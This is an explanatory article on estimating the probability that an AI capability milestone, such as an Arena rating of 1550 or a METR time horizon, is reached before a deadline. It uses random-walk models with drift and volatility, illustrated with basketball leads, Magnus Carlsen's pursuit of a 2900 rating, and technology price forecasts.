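# Estimating the probability that an AI capability milestone is reached before a deadline

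## What it takes to put a probability on a milestone and a date

AI forecasting means predicting when AI systems will reach given levels of ability, and most of its questions specify a date. In 2026, people bet money on which company's model would rank first in the coding scores of LiveBench, a public test of language models, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. On Kalshi, the American exchange that runs the bet, traders bid close to 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic finishes first, which implies a probability near 60%. A panel of eight experts, with the same scores and the same four months remaining, gave Anthropic a median probability of 35%, a little below its figure for OpenAI.

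The traders and the panel could both see the current scores, but they disagreed about how much the scores might still change. Seven of the eight panelists thought an unreleased OpenAI coding model in the GPT-5.6 series was most likely to change the ranking. Estimating a probability therefore requires both the current scores and some account of how scores change and how much they can change in the time left.

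*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, sorts quantitative forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and extrapolation of past trends. The method described here extrapolates a trend, adds an explicit random part, and uses both to compute the chance of a given outcome by a given date. Sports statisticians have used it for decades. In 1994, the statistician Hal Stern used it to calculate a basketball team's chance of winning from its lead and the time left (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023, *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*).

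### Three events that share a deadline

"Before the deadline" can mean three different things, and the sums differ for each.

The LiveBench bet depends only on who is ahead in the table at a fixed date and hour, so a company that leads all autumn and loses first place on December 30 loses the bet. The quantity to follow is the *lead*, how far one competitor is currently ahead of another in points, doublings or months. Arena is a website that rates models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its own page shows a 7-point lead for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but the runner-up is also Google's. For a question about companies, the relevant lead is over the best model from another company. At the end of November that was Meta's Muse Wonder, with 1512 points to Google's 1527 in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the Arena tables, so the lead was 15 points.

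Other bets are on whether any competitor reaches a given level by a deadline. One on Polymarket, a large prediction market, pays out if any model reaches a rating of 1550 on Arena by December 31, 2026, according to rules reproduced on Accrue, a website that lists such markets. Here 1550 is the *threshold*, the level of measured capability that counts as reaching the milestone, and the *gap* is how far a single competitor still is from it. Google's gap on Arena's main list was 23 points at the end of November. The bet uses a separate list without "style control", Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, so Google's gap on that list may be larger or smaller. A model only has to reach 1550 once, so the bet still pays out if a model gets there on December 10 and falls to 1545 by New Year.

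Some forecasts are about which company will reach a milestone first. Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* gives the rules of a bet of this sort, which include the outcome "None in 2026". A company can therefore be the clear favorite among its rivals and still be unlikely to win, because every company may miss the deadline. The forecaster needs to know how far each serious competitor is from 1550 and have some idea of whether the competitors tend to speed up and slow down together.

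The companies' separate chances of reaching 1550 first cannot add up to more than the chance that some model reaches it, because the first to get there has also reached 1550. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, a listing for another bet on this race, showed Claude at 38%, ChatGPT at 11% and Gemini at 8%, or 57% together. Taken at face value, those prices put the chance that some model reaches 1550 before 2027 at 57% or more, although no single company is above 38%. Before quoting a market price as "the chance of 1550", it helps to check whether traders were pricing a particular company getting there first or any model getting there.

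All three calculations require the *remaining time*, from now to the deadline or the finish, and a description of how scores fluctuate over that time.

### From coin tosses to drift and volatility

A counter starts at zero and moves up one step each time a coin lands heads and down one step each time it lands tails. Its average position is zero, but it seldom stays there, so the useful question is how far from zero it typically ends up.

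A counter starts at 0 and moves up 1 when a fair coin lands heads and down 1 when it lands tails. After one toss it is at +1 or −1, so the square of its distance from zero is 1. Two tosses have four equally likely results, +2, 0, 0 and −2, whose squares average 2. After four tosses the average square is 4. The pattern holds because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. If the counter is at 5, the next toss moves it to 6 or 4, whose squares, 36 and 16, average 26, which is one more than 5 squared. The same happens from any position, so every toss adds exactly 1 to the average square. This average is the *variance*, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures the typical distance from zero. After a hundred tosses the variance is 100 and the typical distance is 10. Doubling the typical distance takes four times as many tosses, because most of the ups and downs cancel.

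A trend does not cancel out in this way. Suppose the counter also gets a small push upward at every toss. After a hundred tosses, the pushes have moved it a hundred times as far as one push would, while the random part has grown only tenfold.

*Drift* is the average change per unit of time in the quantity being followed, and *volatility* is the size of the random variation around that average. Suppose a score has a drift of 2 and a volatility of 3 per year. One way to produce this is to divide the year into a hundred steps, each of which raises the score by 0.02 and then moves it up or down by 0.3 on a coin toss. Over the year, the drift adds 100 × 0.02 = 2 and the tosses typically move the score by √100 × 0.3 = 3 in either direction, so the change is 2 ± 3. Over four years, or four hundred steps, the drift adds 8 and the tosses typically move the score by √400 × 0.3 = 6, so the change is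 8 ± 6.

| Remaining time | Trend | Random part (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 |
| 4 years | 8 | 6 |
| 16 years | 32 | 12 |

Over three months, the random part is three times the size of the trend, so even a forecaster who knows the trend exactly knows rather little about the outcome. The two are equal after two and a quarter years, and after that the trend is larger, provided that it lasts.

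The choice of a hundred steps is arbitrary. With ten thousand smaller steps, scaled so that the yearly drift and volatility stay the same, the path looks smoother from a distance. In the limit it becomes *Brownian motion with drift*, a continuous random path whose change over a time T follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean drift × T and variance volatility² × T. The change is normally distributed because a sum of many small independent steps tends toward a normal distribution almost regardless of how the individual steps are distributed.

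The drift of a lead is the difference between the two competitors' drifts. If two companies both improve by 30 points a year, the lead between them has no drift. But the variances of independent competitors add, so if each has a volatility of 3, the lead has a volatility of about 4.2.

The coin also shows why reaching a threshold at some point is more likely than being at or above it at the deadline. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four tosses, five finish at +2 or higher. A sixth (heads, heads, tails, tails) reaches +2 and then falls back to zero, so it would win a bet on reaching +2 but not a bet on finishing there. Mathematicians call the moment when a path first reaches the threshold its *first passage*.

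The standard normal distribution function, written Φ, turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity ends up below the point z standard deviations from its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, since half the bell curve lies below its mean. Φ(1) is about 84%, Φ(2) about 98%, and Φ(−1) about 16%. In the four-year example, the gain is 8 ± 6, so a gain of 14 is one standard deviation above the trend. The score therefore has an 84% chance of gaining less than 14 and a 16% chance of gaining more.

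Measurement error looks like volatility on a chart, but treating it as volatility makes a forecast too uncertain. In its table of November 23, IT之家 gives Google's top model 1527 ± 10 and Meta's 1511 ± 6, with margins that come from the limited number of votes. On the separate list for web coding, the leading entry, a setting of Claude Fable 5.2, lost 14 points in a week, with a margin of ±16. Most likely the model was no worse than the week before, and different people had voted. This kind of error shrinks as votes come in and does not accumulate. A forecaster who took 14 points as a typical week's true movement and multiplied it by the square root of 52 would get a yearly spread of about 100 points, which would make almost any outcome seem plausible.

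### Counting in doublings

Many measures of AI capability grow by multiplication. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has grown from minutes to many hours. On an ordinary scale the yearly gain keeps growing, so no single drift can describe it. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and a constant drift can describe it. Random variation also fits a logarithmic scale better, because a lucky year plausibly multiplies the result by some factor, whatever the starting level, and because a path on that scale can fall any distance without implying a task of negative length.

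Manifold's market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* shows how to convert targets in hours into doublings. The best model of August 2025 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching 6 hours a year later would take about 1.4 doublings, which the market's page gives as roughly one every nine months. Reaching 12 hours would take exactly one more doubling, 2.4 in all, or about one every five months. Counting in doublings lets a forecaster use drift and volatility to estimate the chance of that extra doubling.

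### What the calculation takes for granted

None of this is any better than the assumptions behind it, and AI progress puts pressure on all of them.

The bell curve came from adding many small, independent steps, but scores on AI tests move mainly when a company releases a model. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly leading some benchmarks until the next one arrived. A sudden change too large to be treated as the sum of many small ones is called a *jump*. Over several years a forecaster may be able to ignore jumps, because the combined effect of dozens of releases is fairly smooth. With one month left, the answer can depend on whether a single release comes in time, which a smooth curve describes poorly. Independence matters as much as the size of the steps. If good luck this year makes good luck next year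 more likely, the ups and downs cancel less. In the extreme case, where all four years of the example share the same luck, the random part is 12 instead of 6.

Drift and volatility also have to stay constant. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the figures he had published in March 2025 for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were too slow. One miss by one forecaster is weak evidence about the cause. The trend may have steepened, or he may have measured it badly. Either problem affects a forecast in much the same way, and the resulting error grows faster than ordinary random variation. Someone who believes the drift is 2 a year when it is 3 is off by 1 after one year, well within the random variation of 3. After sixteen years the error is 16, while the random variation is only 12.

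The method also needs the threshold as a number, such as a rating of 1550 on a specified list. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of work, does not provide one. Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts, and they separate the first existence of a capability from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Wording alone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Forecasting platforms avoid this ambiguity by writing concrete criteria that someone can check. But a narrower milestone is easier to reach, and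 the RAND review suggests that this may make the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

The last requirement is a known end date. The bets above all have one written into their rules, so forecasters know how much time remains. A race to general AI has no closing date, so the remaining time is itself a very uncertain estimate. Some milestones, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, don't even have a score that tracks progress toward them. For those, forecasters can use a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

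## A basketball lead and a chess rating: known deadlines and measured progress

A basketball scoreboard shows both the lead and the time remaining, and statisticians can check a formula against tens of thousands of finished games. This makes basketball good for testing how well a formula based on drift and volatility works before applying it to anything harder.

### The chance of finishing ahead

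Call the lead L and the remaining time T, and suppose that the lead follows Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ. The final lead is then normally distributed around L + μT, with a standard deviation of σ√T. The team wins if the final lead is above zero, and zero lies (L + μT)/(σ√T) standard deviations below the average outcome. So:

chance of finishing ahead = Φ((L + μT) / (σ√T))

Hal Stern published this formula in 1994. The top of the fraction is the lead the team can expect to finish with, and the bottom is the typical error in that expectation. As time runs out, the bottom shrinks, so the same lead gives a higher probability of winning. The drift term shrinks faster, in proportion to T instead of √T, so a team's superiority matters a lot at the start and very little in the last minutes.

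*The implied volatility of a sports game* (Polson and Stern, 2015) works through the 2013 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. T is the time remaining, measured in games, so it is 1 at kickoff and 0.5 at half-time. Bettors expected Baltimore to lose to San Francisco by 4 points, which makes Baltimore's drift −4, and the betting odds implied a volatility of 10.6 points. At kickoff Baltimore's chance of winning was Φ(−4/10.6), or 35%. By half-time it led 21–6. Half of the drift was still to come, so its expected final lead was 15 − 2 = 13 points, with a standard deviation of 10.6 × √0.5 = 7.5 points. Dividing 13 by 7.5 gives 1.73, and Φ(1.73) is 96%. Traders on the betting site TradeSports put Baltimore's chance at about 90%.

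Early in the third quarter, with Baltimore ahead 28–6, the stadium lost power for 34 minutes. The market probability slipped from 95% to 94%. The formula's answer would not have changed, because T counts only time in which the lead can change. Baltimore won 34–31, but late in the last quarter San Francisco was close enough to a winning touchdown that traders gave Baltimore little more than a 30% chance. It would take hundreds of games to settle whether 96% or 90% was the better figure at half-time.

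### How well the formula fits

Stern had data on 493 games played in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, from January to April 1992. Chatterjee, Handcock and Simonoff (1995), in *Winning a game by halftime*, give a simple way to see what his model predicts when the teams are equally good. If ties are ignored, one team outscores the other in both halves in 50% of games, and so wins. In the other 50%, each team wins one half, and the halftime leader is equally likely to have the larger or the smaller margin, so it wins half of these games. The halftime leader therefore wins 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a team that leads when a fraction t of the game is over wins with probability ½ + arcsin(√t)/π.

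| Team in the lead after | Predicted share of wins | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Two quarters | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Three quarters | 83.3% | 82.1% |

These predictions don't depend on the volatility, because a more volatile game has proportionally bigger leads and bigger comebacks. The table therefore tests whether changes in the lead in different quarters are independent and whether the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of time, rather than whether Stern had the right volatility.

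The match is closer than one would expect. With 493 games, chance alone would typically shift each percentage by about two points. NBA teams also differ in strength, and a stronger team tends to build a lead and then extend it. That should raise the half-time figure above 75%, so another effect probably offset this.

*Late-Game Reversals in Professional Basketball, Football, and Hockey* (Gill, 2000) examines 1,188 NBA games from the 1997–98 season. Teams that were behind after three quarters outscored their opponents in the fourth by an average of 0.27 points when the home team led and 1.19 when the visitors led. The leaders still won 83.7% of the games that were not tied after three quarters, very near the predicted five in six.

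Gill's figures also roughly fit the rule that the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. The home team's lead after three quarters had a standard deviation of 12.3 points, and the change in the lead during the fourth quarter had a standard deviation of 7.3. Three quarters last three times as long as one, so the ratio should be √3, or about 1.73, and the observed ratio is 1.69. The drift was less regular, since home teams gained an average of 2.6 points over the first three quarters, or about 0.9 per quarter, but only 0.34 in the fourth.

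To use the formula, a forecaster needs values for μ and σ. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022) report in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* that Stern suggested a home advantage of 5 or 6 points a game for basketball. Home teams win roughly 55% to 65% of games, so μ is between 0.12 and 0.39 times σ. Stern also noted that his formula is a probit regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, so a forecaster can estimate μ and σ from the scores during past games and a record of who won.

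The formula leaves out many factors, including the relative strength of the teams and which team has the ball. Shirley's *A Markov Model for Basketball* reports that Stern himself mentioned these two omissions. Shirley simulated games possession by possession and found that having the ball hardly matters when many possessions are left, but matters a good deal when only a few are.

The drift can easily include the teams' relative strength, and further detail then seems to add little. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) tested the live probabilities that ESPN published during 1,213 games of the 2018–19 season. ESPN has disclosed little about its method, but it has data on fouls, substitutions and possession as well as the score. Its forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that teams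 given a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. But they were not significantly better than simple regressions on the score difference and the teams' relative strength, as measured by ESPN's own pre-game forecast. In college basketball, however, Maddox and colleagues improved on Stern's formula by using team ratings and the results of about 30,000 earlier games.

### Never losing the lead

In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) asked how often a lead is "safe", meaning that the score is never level again before the end of the game. A team whose lead is not safe can still win, by losing the lead and then recovering it. The paper's data cover 40,747 games and 1.3 million scoring events in professional basketball, professional and college American football, and professional ice hockey.

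A safe lead is easy to confuse with a win. In one sentence, Clauset and colleagues themselves describe the chance that a lead is safe as the chance that the leading team will win. Slate (2015) distinguished the two in its report on their work.

They calculated the volatility from individual baskets instead of fitting it to results. An NBA game has about 94 scoring events worth 2.07 points on average. If each were equally likely to go to either team, the lead would typically move by √94 × 2.07, or about 20 points, over a game. But a team that scores has to hand over the ball, and it makes the next score only 36% of the time. This alternation reduces the typical movement to 15 points. Real NBA games end with a typical margin of 13.15 points. For the fourth quarter alone, the estimate is 15 × √¼, or 7.5 points, close to the 7.3 Gill found.

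Clauset and colleagues express volatility as a diffusion constant of 0.0391 square points per second. The variance per second, σ², is twice that, or 0.0782. If a team leads an equal opponent by 10 points with 8 minutes left, the variance over the remaining 480 seconds is 0.0782 × 480 = 37.5, so the standard deviation is 6.1 points. The lead is 10/6.1 = 1.63 standard deviations, and Φ(1.63) is about 95%, so the team finishes behind about 5% of the time.

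The chance that the opponent draws level at some point is twice as large, about 10%, so the lead is 90% safe. The doubling follows from the *reflection principle*. The leader must pass through a tie before it can finish behind. Once the teams are tied, and without drift, either is equally likely to finish ahead, because every continuation in which the original leader ends up behind has an equally likely mirror image in which it ends up ahead by the same margin. So the leader finishes behind in exactly half of the games in which the opponent catches it.

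In the earlier example of four coin tosses, only one sequence touches +2 and then falls back below it. It is the mirror image of four heads, the only sequence that ends above +2. The other four sequences that reach +2 end exactly on it, so they aren't doubled. On a continuous path, the chance of ending exactly on the threshold is zero, so the doubling is exact.

Under the rule Clauset and colleagues derive for basketball, a lead is 90% safe when it equals 0.46 times the square root of the seconds remaining. That is about 5 points with 2 minutes left, 10 points with 8 minutes, or 20 points with 32 minutes. An older rule by the analyst Bill James subtracts 3 from the lead, adds half a point if the leader has the ball or subtracts half a point if the opponent does, squares the result and divides it by the seconds remaining. For a 10-point lead with 8 minutes left, it gives only 10% to 12% if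 the leader or nobody has the ball, and less if the opponent does. At that stage, it treats a lead as completely safe only at about 25 points. James's rule may therefore suit viewers who want to be certain before they switch off, but it is a poor guide to the probability that a lead will hold.

The NBA data follow the random-walk prediction closely, though real leads are a little less safe than the formula implies, by 6.2% at most. One likely reason is that NBA teams score much faster in the last two and a half minutes, so the lead moves more than constant volatility would predict. Unequal strength would matter less in the example. If the leader were 5 points a game better than its opponent, it would expect to gain 0.8 points over the last 8 minutes, which would raise its chance of finishing ahead from 95% to 96%. If it were 5 points worse, the chance would be 93%.

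*Predicting the Maximum Lead from Final Scores in Basketball* (Schwarz, 2012) also applied a model of this kind to a season of the top German league, and predicted the home team's largest lead during a game fairly accurately from the final scores. Clauset and colleagues calculated that the last tie between equal teams is most likely to come near the start or end of a game and least likely to come in the middle. By their formula, about one game in five has its last tie in the final tenth of the playing time, so a change of leader shortly before a deadline is not unusual.

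### Sports with few scores

A random walk made of ninety small steps looks fairly smooth. In the other sports, the steps are much rarer, and in football they are also large.

| Sport | Scoring events per game | Average points per event |
|---|---|---|
| Professional basketball | 93.6 | 2.07 |
| College football | 8.5 | 5.98 |
| Professional football | 7.8 | 5.40 |
| Professional ice hockey | 5.4 | 1.00 |

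The safe-lead formula fits hockey well, even though hockey has the fewest scores and one would expect the fit to get worse down the table. The formula fits football less well and college football worst, where small leads are much safer than it predicts. Clauset and colleagues suspect that the reason is unequal teams. College football has many mismatches, and a 3-point lead held by a far better team is likely to grow. If they are right, the formula's main error in college football is that it leaves out drift, and the lumpiness of the scores is secondary.

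Gill's hockey model shows how much it matters that scores move in jumps. It counts whole goals, which arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). For a two-goal lead with one period left, it gives the leader a 92% chance of winning at home and 88% away, and most of the remaining games end in a tie. Stern's formula, with the volatility that Clauset and colleagues use for hockey, gives a 93% chance of finishing ahead. His formula treats the lead as continuous and so has no ties, but if each tie in Gill's model counts as half a win, the two methods agree to within about two percentage points. Stern also tried his formula on baseball, where scores look far too discrete for it, and to his surprise it came reasonably close to earlier calculations.

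Stern's formula becomes unreliable near the end of a game, when one score can undo the whole lead. Suppose a football team leads by 5 points with 2 of the 60 minutes left. With the Super Bowl's volatility of 10.6 points, the remaining standard deviation is 10.6 × √(2/60) = 1.9 points, and the formula makes the lead more than 99% likely to hold. But a touchdown and the extra point are worth 7 points, so 99% is far too high if the opponent is already near the goal line, and bettors at the Super Bowl did not believe such a figure.

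As a remedy, Polson and Stern describe adding jumps to the Brownian motion. At random moments the lead changes by a whole score, for example 2, 3 or 7 points in either direction. A forecaster then also has to know how often jumps come and how large they are. Two betting prices were enough to determine the drift and the volatility, but they can't determine the jumps too, so the forecaster has to estimate their frequency and size from past games or by judgment.

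### Reaching a threshold

Estimating whether a lead is safe is the same problem as estimating whether a competitor will reach a capability milestone, because both depend on whether a gap falls to zero in the remaining time. If the gap has no drift, then by the reflection principle the chance of reaching a threshold within that time is twice the chance of being above it at the end.

With drift, the mirror images are no longer equally likely. Take two paths that would be equally likely without drift and that finish x points apart. Drift makes the higher one e^(μx/σ²) times as likely as the lower one. Weighting the mirror images accordingly gives the first-passage formula, in which G is the gap:

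chance of reaching the threshold = Φ((μT − G) / (σ√T)) + e^(2μG/σ²) × Φ((−G − μT) / (σ√T))

The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at the deadline. The second is the chance of having reached it earlier but being below it at the deadline. If μ is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the two terms are equal, so the total is again twice the first term. Clauset and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for leads between unequal teams.

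If the drift is negative, the chance stays below 1 however long the competitor keeps trying. As T grows, the first term goes to zero and the whole expression approaches e^(2μG/σ²).

### Magnus Carlsen and 2900

In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated chess player, announced that he wanted to raise his rating to 2900. Bendre, Maharaj and colleagues (2022) used Stern's model to estimate his chances in *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900*. Carlsen was rated 2860 that August, so he needed 40 more points.

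Chess ratings follow a system devised by Arpad Elo. A player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, the player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant K, which is 10 for grandmasters. Carlsen has the highest rating, so he loses points even when he draws. Against Ding Liren, then second in the world with 2806, he would lose about 0.8 points for a draw and 5.8 for a loss.

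Bendre and colleagues simulated Carlsen's next 200 games 2,000 times. When they assumed he would play as he had in his 110 classical games from 2020 to 2022, when his rating fell by an average of 0.11 points per game (standard deviation 2.67), he reached 2900 in 4.5% of the runs. When they assumed the form of his 78 games in 2019, a hot streak in which he gained an average of 0.48 points per game (standard deviation 2.42), he reached it in 80%. Carlsen had suggested that a K of 15 would give him a reasonable chance, and with that value the results rose to 18% and 95%.

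We can check the two formulas against these results. At his 2020–22 form, Carlsen's rating would drift by −0.11 × 200 = −22 points over 200 games, with a standard deviation of 2.67 × √200 = 37.8 points. To finish at 2900 or above, he must end up 62 points above that trend, which is 1.64 standard deviations. The chance of this is about 5%.

The first-passage formula adds a second term to give the chance of reaching 2900 at any time before the deadline. This term is e^(−2 × 0.11 × 40 / 2.67²), or 0.29, multiplied by Φ((−40 + 22)/37.8) = Φ(−0.48), or 0.32. The product is about 9%, which brings the total to 14%. With unlimited time, the chance would approach the value of the exponential, so on this form Carlsen would have only a 29% chance of ever reaching 2900.

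The table also shows the other three cases. With a K of 15, every gain and loss is 1.5 times as large, so the drift and volatility are too.

| Form and K | Simulation | At 2900 or above after 200 games | Reaches 2900 within 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–22, K = 10 | 4.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 2020–22, K = 15 | 18% | 10% | 30% |
| 2019, K = 10 | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| 2019, K = 15 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

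The simulation's apparent agreement with the end-of-period formula in the top row is a coincidence. The simulation counted every run in which Carlsen reached 2900, even if he dropped back afterwards, so its 4.5% should be compared with the first-passage formula's 14%. The first-passage formula is too high in all four rows.

The most likely reason is that a chess rating is pulled back toward the player's true strength. When his rating is above that strength, his expected score is higher too, so he gains fewer points from wins and does worse from draws. Against an opponent rated 2740, Carlsen's expected score is 0.67 when he is rated 2860 and 0.72 when he is rated 2900. With a K of 10, he would therefore gain about half a point less per game at 2900 than at 2860 for the same results. If he played as he did in 2020–22, his average change per game would fall from −0.11 to −0.6 by the time he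 reached 2900. If he played as he did in 2019, it would fall from +0.48 to almost zero, so his rating would level off at about 2900 instead of reaching 2956, as it would if the average change stayed constant.

A random walk with such a pull toward a resting level is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. With a pull of half a point per game for every 40 rating points from that level, and 1.5 times that for a K of 15, the chances of reaching 2900 are roughly 4%, 17%, 80% and 95%. These are all close to the simulation's results, so Bendre and colleagues probably recalculated each rating change from the simulated rating at that moment. Carlsen's real ratings also suggest such a pull. A random walk with his volatility but no pull would typically cover a range of about 45 points in 110 games, but according to the study his rating had not fluctuated by more than 20 points in two years.

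Most of the difference between 4.5% and 80% comes from the drift, which the data barely constrain. If each game is an independent draw, 110 games determine the average change only to within about 0.25 points (2.67/√110), more than twice the size of the average itself. At the two ends of that range, −0.36 and +0.14 points per game, the first-passage formula gives less than 2% and 55%. The same 110 games determine the volatility to within about 7%, and an error of that size moves the answer only between 11% and 17%.

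Luck could also account for much of the difference between the two periods, whose averages differ by 0.59 points per game with a standard error of 0.37. Bendre and colleagues picked 2019 because it was a hot streak, and a period chosen for its good results usually overstates how well the player is likely to do next. The 80% is best read as the chance if Carlsen could play as he did in 2019 for 200 games in a row.

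A higher K helps him even when the drift is against him. If he plays as he did in 2020–22, it raises his chance from 4.5% to 18%, although it also increases his average rating loss per game. When the trend leads away from the threshold, only an unusually good run can reach it, and larger swings make such a run more likely. For a team defending a lead, larger swings make losing it more likely.

The study's deadline is a number of games rather than a date. Carlsen played his 110 games in a little over two and a half years, and at that pace 200 more would take him until spring 2027. In mid-2025 his rating was about 2840, so the gap had widened from 40 points to 60.

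## Technology prices: how well past drift and volatility predict the future

Magnus Carlsen's chance of reaching a 2900 rating depended mostly on his drift, which 110 games were too few to estimate precisely. Extrapolating a technology's price trend poses the same problem, and the price record is usually short. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured the resulting errors by making thousands of forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the prices that followed.

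Farmer and Lafond model the natural logarithm of a technology's inflation-adjusted cost as a random walk with drift. A drift of −0.10 a year means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The data come mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and cover 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. The last row of the table shows one of the 13 they dropped.

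| Technology | Drift per year | Volatility | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | 12 years |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | +0.13 | 0.22 | cost rose |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

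### Forecasting from past dates

To forecast solar module prices from 1990, Farmer and Lafond averaged the five yearly price changes from 1985 to 1990 and extended that average from the 1990 price for up to 20 years. They did this for every technology and every starting year the data allowed, producing 6,391 forecasts. Six prices is a very short record, but requiring a longer one would have left far fewer forecasts to check.

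A 20% error is large for polystyrene but small for DNA sequencing, so they divided each error by the technology's own volatility, estimated from the same five changes. This let them pool all the errors and compare them with a single theoretical curve. Because five changes give only a rough estimate of volatility, they used Student's t distribution, which resembles the bell curve but gives large errors a higher probability.

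### Why drift is hard to estimate

If the record covers R years, the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by R. The values in between cancel out.

Over those R years, the random part of the path has a standard deviation of σ√R. Dividing by R gives the standard error of the estimated drift, called s here:

s = σ/√R

Taking readings weekly instead of yearly doesn't reduce s, because the drift estimate still depends only on the first and last readings. More frequent readings do improve the volatility estimate if measurement error is small. Only a longer record reduces s, and halving s takes a record four times as long.

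The end-of-period formula needs a correction for this. The forecaster expects a gain of μT in the remaining time T. The actual gain differs from this for two reasons. Future random changes contribute a variance of σ²T. An error of s in the drift repeats itself every year, so it grows to sT, with a variance of s²T². The future changes are independent of the past ones that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add. For a gap G:

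chance of being past the threshold at the deadline = Φ((μT − G) / √(σ²T + s²T²))

Replacing s with σ/√R turns the variance into σ²(T + T²/R), the expression that Farmer and Lafond use. Volatility and drift error contribute equally when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and drift error is larger for longer forecasts. The next table uses a volatility of 0.8 doublings a year and a record of 3 years, which makes s 0.8/√3, or 0.46 doublings a year.

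| Remaining time | Error from volatility | Error from drift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 20 years | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

Suppose an AI system is 4 doublings short of some threshold and has been improving by 2 doublings a year, with the same volatility and record. The deadline is 2.5 years away, so the expected gain is 5 doublings, one more than the system needs. If the drift were known exactly, the standard deviation would be 0.8 × √2.5 = 1.26 doublings, and the chance of being past the threshold at the deadline would be Φ(1/1.26), or 79%. Error in the drift estimate has its own standard deviation of 0.46 × 2.5 = 1.15 doublings. The combined standard deviation is √(1.26² + 1.15²) = 1.71 doublings, which lowers the chance to Φ(1/1.71), or 72%.

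For a bet that pays if the system reaches the threshold at any time before the deadline, the forecaster can average the first-passage formula over the possible drifts. In this example, the correction lowers the probability of reaching the threshold in time from 83% to 76%.

Correcting for uncertainty about the drift moves every probability toward 50%, so it sometimes raises the probability. With a gap of 6 doublings instead of 4, the expected gain falls one doubling short, and the correction raises the chance from 21% to 28%. A forecaster who ignores the correction will be overconfident about both likely and unlikely milestones.

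It also limits how confident a forecaster can be about the distant future. As T grows, the chance approaches Φ(μ/s) instead of 100%, because the true trend may be flat or point the other way. With only six years of polystyrene prices and the drift and volatility in the first table, s is 0.04, so the chance that polystyrene will be cheaper than it is today never exceeds 93%, however distant the deadline.

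### Correlated shocks

The variance of the errors in the 6,391 forecasts did grow roughly in proportion to T + T²/R, out to 20 years. When drift is estimated from five yearly changes, error in the estimated drift should make up four-fifths of the variance at 20 years, so a model with volatility alone would have badly underestimated the errors.

But the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, in which an unusually good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. In their extended model, each year's change is the drift, plus a new shock, plus θ times the previous year's shock. They found that θ = 0.63 matches the errors well at nearly every forecast horizon. With that value, a shock that moves the log price by 1 this year eventually moves it by 1.63. Over long periods, the variance is about 1.9 times what it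 would be for independent changes of the same size (the ratio is (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)), so typical errors are about 38% larger.

Part of the correlation may arise because many of the prices are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes look related even when they aren't.

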